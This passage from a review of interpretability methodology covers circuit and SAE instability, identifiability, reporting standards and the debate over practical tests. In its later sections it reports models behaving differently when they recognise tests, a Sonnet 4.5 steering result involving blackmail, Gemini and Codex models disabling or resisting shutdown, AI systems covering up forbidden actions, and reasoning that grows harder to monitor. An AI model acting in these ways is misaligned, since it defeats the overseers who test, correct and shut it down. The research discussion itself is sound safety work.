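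*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) points out that circuits also vary, because they depend on the sampled inputs and the selection rule as well as the model, and that papers seldom report this uncertainty. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) examines gradient attribution with averaged gradients, the approach that did best in the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark. The circuit it finds can change with a new sample of prompts from the same source, but a better estimator greatly reduces this variation. Rephrasing the prompts also changes the circuit, and this is harder to fix because the model seems to use different circuits for different phrasings. A circuit's score can also vary widely between individual prompts, but the paper considers this mostly harmless because extreme scores often come from how the score is defined.

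Repeating measurements on a second dataset can show which findings are specific to the first. *A Circuit, Not The Circuit* (2026) studies Mamba-2, a language model that isn't a transformer, and repeats 102 of its measurements on different text. One pattern, which involved line breaks, was specific to the original Wikipedia text.

### When instability matters

Unstable features are not always a problem. Suppose a team trains an SAE, picks 20 features and builds a deception detector from them. If it repeats the whole process with five seeds and every detector catches between 88% and 90% of deceptive responses, it makes little difference that the 20 features change each time. If the detectors catch anywhere from 60% to 95%, the team can't predict well how the next one will perform. The team should therefore repeat the entire process, including the downstream task, and report the spread of results.

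Gerasimov and colleagues give a reason why results might be stable when features aren't. They deleted features from an SAE and measured the effect on its reconstructions and on GPT-2's predictions. Deleting unstable features did much less damage than deleting stable ones, even when they deleted four times as many unstable features to compensate for their being active less often. The unstable features also filled roughly the same region of activation space in every run, though the SAEs seem to divide up this region differently. In a synthetic test, they put 20 of 100 true features in a single plane. The SAEs found the other 80 almost every time, but features in the plane recurred only about a quarter of the time.

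Instability matters more for claims about one particular feature, and most for claims that a feature is absent. Paulo and Belrose mention the hope that researchers could list every feature in a model and so check that the model will never lie. If only 30% of features recur, the absence of a deception feature from one SAE is weak evidence that the model has none. The small average effect of unstable features does little to reduce this concern, because it was measured on ordinary text and a dangerous behaviour may be rare.

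### When several explanations fit

Repeating an experiment can't show which of several explanations is right if they all pass every time. In statistics, a quantity is identifiable if enough data would determine its value. If the data only show that $a + b = 10$, then $a$ is not identifiable, however much data there is.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies this idea to explanations by treating each one as a simplified model that answers questions about the network. Its error is

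$$L(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q\sim\mu}\left[D\big(q(\mathcal{C}),\, S_e(q)\big)\right]$$

where $q$ is a question drawn from a chosen set $\mu$, $q(\mathcal{C})$ is the network's true answer, $S_e(q)$ is the answer that explanation $e$ implies, and $D$ measures the difference. If the questions are interchange interventions and $D$ is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one, then $1 - L$ is the IIA. The explanation is identifiable if only one candidate has the lowest error.

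For example, a network might copy its input, 0 or 1, to two components, A and B, and output 1 if either component is 1. The table shows the network's output and the predictions of three possible circuits.

| | Input 0 | Input 1 | Input 0, A set to 1 | Input 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Circuit with A only | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Circuit with B only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
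| Circuit with A and B | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three circuits perform perfectly on ordinary inputs. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the only correct one and doesn't decide between A and B. The interventions in the last two columns distinguish the circuits, but in a large network nobody knows in advance which interventions will do that. Choosing the wrong circuit also matters in practice, because someone who believed that the behaviour ran through A alone might try to disable it by removing A, which would have no effect.

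In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, some of the same researchers (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) had already counted how many explanations can fit one network. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network could compute this as "at least one, but not both", or as "the first without the second, or the second without the first".

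They first tried every possible circuit and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly. For each circuit, they listed the ways of reading its neurons as logic gates that were consistent with the activations. There were 536 on average, or about 45,500 explanations in all. They then worked in the other direction, starting with two algorithms and looking for places in the network that implement them. They found 159 places with a perfect IIA, including some for each algorithm.

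As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first approach and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one match between an algorithm and a place, and none had exactly one circuit with one interpretation.

These totals overstate the number of different algorithms, because the same algorithm in two places counts as two explanations. The networks are also tiny and have far more capacity than such an easy task needs. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logic gates at once, the number of explanations fell as they added gates, up to four. Nobody can run a complete count on a language model, but it has to do many things with its weights, so it may leave less room for rival explanations. However, a larger network that told handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 valid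 circuits in its last few layers alone.

### Replies to the identifiability problem

One reply is that a phenomenon can have several correct explanations. Physicists can describe the same motion with Lagrangian or Hamiltonian mechanics, which start from different quantities and predict the same results. Similarly, an explanation of a model in terms of concepts and one in terms of attention heads could both be correct because they describe different levels. This reply works well for many apparent conflicts, but not for the XOR results, because all of those explanations concern the same behaviour at the same level.

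A more practical reply is to choose between the explanations by testing them on new inputs. A sentence about a female doctor would do this in Lee and colleagues' translation example. This often works for language models, because they can always receive new inputs. It can't work for XOR, which has only four possible inputs (apart from noise), because every circuit on the list already gets all four right. Rival explanations of that kind differ only in how they describe the inside of the network.

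If two explanations agree on every input, someone who only wants to predict the model's outputs can use either. Méloux and colleagues consider this position reasonable, and note that the developers of DAS partly relied on it in the dispute about dormant pathways. It is less satisfactory for someone who wants to repair the model, as the example with A and B shows. Someone who believes that a network runs one particular algorithm also needs evidence that rules out the alternatives. When the evidence doesn't rule them out, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends reporting every explanation that fits, for instance "either A or B is enough", instead of only the one the method happened to return.

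### What a sound report contains

The report should include a null model, which shows what the method finds when there is nothing to find, using random weights, shuffled labels or mismatched explanations. Some controls, such as randomly rotating a layer's activations, require no retraining and at most one extra run of the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same requirement to practical benchmarks, because a tool can also appear useful by chance, but exempts exploratory work, which is meant to suggest hypotheses.

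**Uncertainty.** A margin of error should cover everything that could have turned out differently, including seeds, prompts and models. Many studies make numerous predictions about a few models, and predictions about the same model tend to succeed or fail together. If there are $n$ predictions in total, $m$ per model, and results for the same model have a correlation of $\rho$, the study has about as much information as

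$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent predictions. With 20 models, 90 predictions for each and a correlation of 0.1, the 1,800 predictions are worth about 180. A margin of error that ignored this would be about three times too small.

Researchers can preregister a test by writing down the hypothesis, the analysis and the standard for success before they see the results. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) argues that a numerical pass mark prevents researchers from quietly replacing a failed claim with a weaker one. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) describes a study in which researchers worded three possible conclusions before extending a pilot from 40 neurons to 400. Where preregistration is impractical, a held-out test that researchers use only once gives some of the same protection.

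*What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (2026) lists failed hypotheses in an appendix. One would have counted as a success only if the effect went beyond matched null models, appeared on held-out data and had the same direction across several models and tasks. *Before the Choice* (2026) reports a preregistered test of whether a probe could read information about an unchosen option from a model's activations. On 293 pairs of examples, the probe did about as well as chance and far worse than a baseline that used the text and the model's actual choice. The paper records the hypothesis as not met and rules out using that test set to choose new methods. It leaves open whether the information was missing from the activations or the probe failed to find it.

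## Whether practical usefulness is the right test

Most of the tests described so far judge an interpretability tool by whether it helps with some task. Researchers disagree about whether that is the right standard, and three statements of the main positions appeared within nine days in December 2025. In Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Neel Nanda and seven colleagues explained why they had stopped trying to reverse-engineer networks completely and would measure their progress on practical tasks instead. In *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, Leo Gao (2025), who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was expressing a personal opinion, defended the goal of complete reverse-engineering. Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, argued that researchers should also pursue questions with no practical purpose.

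Advocates of practical tests argue that understanding a model should change what people can do with it, that researchers can use tasks to find out when they are fooling themselves, and that progress on well-chosen tasks carries over to the problems that matter.

### Proxy tasks

The Google DeepMind team's priority is to make artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people, go well. The team can't experiment on future models, so it works on proxy tasks, which are objective tasks on today's models that should track progress towards a longer-term goal the team calls a North Star. A task is a good proxy if success on it would convince the researchers that they had come closer to the goal.

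Their main example is Anthropic's alignment testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly dropped to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic took the difference between the model's activations on a prompt about being in a test and on one about talking to a real user, then subtracted it while the model ran. The rate rose to about 8%. Here the North Star is to stop future models from behaving differently under test, and the proxy task is to suppress that behaviour in a current model.

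Another example needed no access to the model's internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was given maths problems and told that it would shut down before it finished them. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when the prompt asked it to allow the shutdown, which looked like self-preservation. The Google DeepMind team read the model's written reasoning and concluded that it was confused about which instruction came first. Once the prompt made clear that shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. The team stopped there because they recommend starting with the simplest method and using harder ones only if it fails. The research group Palisade later found that some Codex models occasionally resist shutdown even with this instruction, so confusion may not explain every case.

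Google DeepMind lets researchers start a project without a task and follow their curiosity for a fixed period, ideally about two weeks. They should then look for a task that would confirm what they think they have found. If they can't find one, they should normally try something else.

### Should understanding change what people can do?

A proxy task can be as simple as a prediction that follows from an explanation. In one project the team supervised, researchers compared a model trained to reason at length with the base model it came from. The two differed mainly at the start of certain sentences, such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model went back to reconsider. The researchers guessed that the base model could already backtrack but didn't do it at the right times. To test this, they had the base model write the text and used the reasoning model only to determine when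 to backtrack. The combination recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance, as their guess implied.

Orgad and colleagues want usefulness to be a core criterion, but not a requirement for every paper. They give a similar reason for practical tests, which is that a working application is evidence that a finding reflects the model and isn't an artefact of the analysis.

The benefits of understanding can arrive late and in a form nobody foresaw. Bau's example is the glassmakers of Murano, near Venice. Around 1600 they were making spectacles, a practical product that changed many lives. In 1609 Galileo ground Murano glass into lenses for a telescope and showed Venice's senators ships hours before they were visible to the naked eye. The senators doubled his salary. Then he pointed the telescope at the sky, where there was nothing of practical use to look for, and saw the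 moons of Jupiter. Bau thinks AI offers a similar opportunity to learn what thinking is, because it gives people a second example of intelligence, and one they can take apart.

A reader objected that Galileo's curiosity wasn't idle, since he hoped to shed light on the great scientific questions of his time, and Bau agreed. The story also gives some support to practical tests, because the senators could check the telescope by waiting for the ships to arrive. There was therefore already good reason to trust it when Galileo looked at Jupiter, whereas a new interpretability method often has no similar record of successful checks.

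Some interpretability research has also proved useful only later. Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, responds to the claim that the field has produced no major innovations by listing findings that later led to better models. For example, the discovery of induction heads, which continue repeated text, helped researchers improve state space models, an alternative to transformers. Orgad and colleagues trace some methods for editing facts in a model back to exploratory work that described MLP layers as a kind of memory. These examples show that research driven by curiosity can prove useful, but they don't show how often it does, because they include only successes.

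One commenter on the Google DeepMind post objects that Newton and Darwin could hardly have predicted how their theories would change the world. The commenter argues that they would have done worse if they had considered only plans that might work within ten years, the team's horizon. The team concedes that the most important insights may come from undirected research, and its members disagree about how much of it to do. But they argue that many interpretability researchers already prefer such work, so the field would gain if some of them moved towards practical problems.

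With the two-week limit, a team can try twenty ideas in 40 weeks, whereas giving each idea a year would take twenty years. But if the one good idea needs six months to show any promise, the team will miss it. Google DeepMind allows extensions when there are signs of progress, and longer periods when experiments are slow.

Researchers can also succeed at a task without understanding much. Lindsey's team had a very incomplete picture of what was happening inside Sonnet 4.5, and Google DeepMind cites the case as evidence that partial understanding can be enough. The steering vector was useful, but its success is little evidence of how the model recognises that it is being tested. Conversely, a true explanation can fail a practical test, as the rule about steady income did in the loan example.

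A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the pragmatic interpretability trap*, warns that researchers who try to measure both usefulness and understanding will end up neglecting understanding. Their projects involve the extra work of studying a model's internals, but continue only if they beat black-box methods, which don't require that work. A real discovery about how a model works could then be abandoned because it didn't improve a metric. The post argues that natural language autoencoders may fail by both standards, because nobody can tell which part of an activation produced a given sentence, and the sentence may describe reasoning that never took place.

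Google DeepMind's team gives a partial answer by arguing that comparison with baselines matters most for new methods. In its view, a project that tries to explain something mainly has to make a correct, non-trivial prediction. But the team also thinks most of the field's contributions to safety are methods, so in practice much of the work would still have to beat the baselines.

### Do tasks expose self-deception?

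The team's experience with SAEs is good evidence that they can. For the first half of 2024, it mostly tried to lower the reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk given the day after the post appeared, Nanda recalls learning very little in those months. A perfect reconstruction would have been excellent but was unrealistic, and nobody knew how low the error had to be for an SAE to be useful.

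The team learned more once it tried to use SAEs for tasks such as detecting harmful requests, where SAEs performed worse than a linear probe. It still considers SAEs useful for suggesting hypotheses, but it doubts that reconstruction scores could have made it confident enough to move away from SAE research.

Without a task to test a method on, researchers may never find out that it fails. They can improve its scores for years, but they can't learn from the scores alone that a simpler method would have worked.

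Gao agrees that a field needs good feedback but thinks attempts at full understanding can provide their own. One test replaces a feature's activations with those its written description predicts and checks whether the model still performs as well. Another applies causal scrubbing to a circuit. All existing methods score zero on the strictest tests that researchers seeking full understanding can devise, so these researchers use weaker tests and try to make them stricter over time.

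Gao sees progress since the circuit for the "Mary and John" sentences, which contains whole attention heads, each with 64 channels, and doesn't cover the MLP layers. Gao and colleagues have since trained models with sparse connections, in which about half a dozen channels and neurons can explain a behaviour of similar complexity. They also used a slightly stricter test, replacing everything outside the circuit with its average over all the training data instead of over prompts for the same task. But they built these models to be easy to interpret. Gao expects that researchers can extend the technique to existing models, which would be a stronger result.

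Researchers also have little reason to write papers about circuits that pass stricter tests, because these circuits may look no more impressive than older ones that passed weaker tests. Gao wants the field to give more credit for rigour.

Relying on internal tests is risky because several have already misled people. For example, descriptions of SAE features from random networks often scored well. Google DeepMind therefore wants the final check to involve more than interpretability's own concepts. Showing that a steering vector made from prompts about tests increases blackmail is stronger evidence than showing that a feature has causal effects and top examples that suggest it represents awareness of being tested.

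Practical results can mislead as well. The vector that Lindsey's team subtracted from Sonnet 4.5 might have contained concepts related to misbehaviour as well as to testing. In that case, subtracting it could have caused the misbehaviour, and the 8% would not be evidence of what Sonnet does when it believes a situation is real. Google DeepMind doesn't think this happened but considers it an important possibility to check.

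The same case shows why researchers shouldn't always optimise for the result they report. If Lindsey's team had picked the vector that produced the most misbehaviour, it would have favoured vectors that cause misbehaviour directly. It needed to choose a vector for suppressing awareness of the test, so that the misbehaviour rate remained an independent measurement. This criterion didn't settle the choice, because several vectors stopped the model from mentioning tests without making it blackmail anyone.

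According to Google DeepMind, Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not very helpful during the research. Lindsey's group began one project by asking what a chatbot's "Assistant" character is. They explored for a month or two without a clear goal until they found a direction that seemed to represent the character. This gave them something to test, such as whether strengthening that direction makes a model harder to jailbreak. Google DeepMind thinks this approach suits a team with good judgement and early access to new frontier models, where there is plenty to discover, but that most researchers need more structure.

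### Does progress on tasks carry over?

A proxy task can stop being a good proxy once people optimise for it. Google DeepMind gives the example of a lie detector that works only when a model's reasoning explicitly includes something like "I should lie now". The detector could get a perfect score on a benchmark of such cases and still miss strategic deception. The team recommends testing on different kinds of data, looking for ways a method could do well on the task without serving the goal, and changing the task when that happens, though these precautions work only for differences between the task and the goal that somebody thinks of.

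Some problems have no good task yet. For example, future models might reason in vectors instead of words, and detecting deception in those vectors would then be very important. But nobody knows enough about such models to build a convincing test. In such cases, Google DeepMind usually prefers to wait until more capable models make the problem easier to study. Waiting makes sense if a problem first appears in a mild form, but it is much riskier if the first clear example is already dangerous.

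Gao mainly worries that a fix nobody understands may stop working without warning. Someone who repairs software by switching settings on and off until it works doesn't know what will break it next. A developer who knew why a safety method worked would have a better idea of which changes to a model might defeat it. Understanding might also help when several explanations fit the same behaviour, as they could with a model that is hiding its aims. Gao compares understanding a model to using a debugger, which can reveal many wrong assumptions at once, rather than printing a few values at a time.

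A commenter on Gao's post doubts that anyone can fully understand an AI model, because it contains far more detail than a person can hold in mind. Even to answer one question about the model with certainty, researchers would have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in it that changes the answer. They could settle for good but imperfect arguments, but then it is unclear how their work would differ from pragmatic interpretability.

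Another commenter thinks that pragmatic methods can ultimately achieve less. If developers use a signal from a model's internals to decide how to train it, they encourage the model to hide whatever the signal detects. Deeper understanding might be more robust and let developers correct the cause of a problem. This commenter would consider research promising if it could produce results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI. Google DeepMind especially values work that produces results within two to five years, because it thinks AGI could plausibly arrive in that time.

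Part of the disagreement is about whether we need to know in advance that a safety method will work. The commenter who brought up Newton and Darwin thinks that research aimed at fundamental understanding could give us that knowledge, and that relying on engineering means relying on luck. Another replies that most progress comes from incremental work. On this view, a method such as monitoring a model's reasoning could prevent a catastrophe even if nobody could have been sure beforehand that it would.

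Understanding does not automatically carry over to new systems either. Google DeepMind points out that if AGI turns out to be very different from current language models, much of today's interpretability research won't transfer.

### Full understanding of very small models

Gao admits to having no watertight definition of full understanding. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which researches the theory of AI alignment, has a more precise one and tries to meet it on tiny networks. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) presents a collection of networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, which ARC trained on simple algorithmic tasks. As of January 2026, the largest network that ARC believed it more or less fully understood had 32 parameters. ARC had also put substantial effort into understanding one with 432 parameters, but had failed.

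That network reads ten numbers and gives the position of the second largest. It has 16 hidden neurons and 432 parameters, of which 16 are weights from the input to the neurons, 256 are weights between the neurons, and 160 are weights from the neurons to the output. Gemma-3-4B-it has about nine million times as many parameters.

ARC treats an explanation as an estimate of how well a network performs, reached by reasoning from the network's structure instead of running it on examples. For the 432-parameter network, "10%, because there are ten positions to choose from" would already count as an estimate, though a very crude one. To judge whether an estimate is any good, ARC can compare it with random sampling. If a network's true accuracy is $p$, testing it on $N$ random inputs gives an expected squared error of

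$$\frac{p(1-p)}{N}$$

If a network's accuracy is 95%, estimating it from 10,000 inputs typically gives an error of about 0.2 percentage points. An estimate based on the network's structure should be at least as accurate for the same amount of computation. Hilton writes that ARC would consider meeting this standard a major breakthrough for most of the larger networks in the collection, including the one with 432 parameters.

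Sampling is hard to beat at measuring ordinary performance, but it is poor at finding rare failures. If a network fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have a 99.9% chance of finding no failures. Estimating such small probabilities is one application ARC has in mind.

ARC uses a stricter method, called surprise accounting, to decide whether it fully understands a network. The method measures surprise in bits, so ten coin tosses all landing heads would count as 10 bits. The total includes anything unexpected that the explanation relies on, such as weights that happen to cancel out, and anything about the network's accuracy that is still surprising after the explanation. ARC considers the network fully understood if the total is no more than the number of bits of optimisation that went into selecting the network.

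For example, picking the best of 1,024 random networks takes 10 bits of selection. If an explanation of the chosen network leaves a total of 30 bits, it is probably missing something, because the selection can account for only 10 of them.

ARC's standard involves no downstream task, but its comparison with sampling works much like one, because an explanation has to yield a numerical prediction and match a simple baseline. Even with an accurate estimate of average performance, a user still wouldn't know which inputs the network will get wrong.

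Researchers also mean different things by full understanding. Gao says the circuits in sparse models are often simple enough to fully understand with a day's work, while Hilton doesn't think the field is close to fully understanding the AlgZoo networks in ARC's sense. Hilton thinks ambitious researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding enormous models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones.

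### How the laboratories' priorities have changed

The podcaster Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda, reports that Nanda considers the field's most ambitious vision "probably dead". Cammarata is much more optimistic, and argues that researchers can study a network's own neurons without first untangling them. Almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret in an early image model, but 99–100% were after architectural improvements, with the same model size and training data. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI has held talks about acquiring or working with Goodfire, where Cammarata works, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in this research.

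Anthropic has moved closer to Google DeepMind's position. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 3 December 2026) explains that Anthropic's interpretability team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks by breaking them into interpretable components. In the year before the update, the team shifted towards research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It now concentrates on detecting misaligned behaviour that a model doesn't put into words and on finding the causes of unwanted behaviour, while continuing basic research on how models think and generalise.

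There are now real incidents to investigate. Claude and other AI systems have directed cyberattacks at real people and systems, and have tried to cover up actions they weren't allowed to take. Investigators often need to know what a model was "thinking" when it acted, or what in its context led it to do so.

Lindsey also expects that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will become a less reliable way to catch problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

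If this trend continues, the results of practical tests will go out of date. A white-box tool may add nothing today because the model's written reasoning already contains the answer, but the same tool could become valuable if the reasoning no longer contains it. Google DeepMind explained Gemini's resistance to shutdown by reading its reasoning, which would have been much harder if Gemini hadn't written it down.

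Current white-box tools may not be able to meet the greater need for them, though. Investigators want to know which parts of the context caused a model's behaviour, and Karvonen and colleagues found that language models predicted this no better with tools for reading activations than with the conversation alone.
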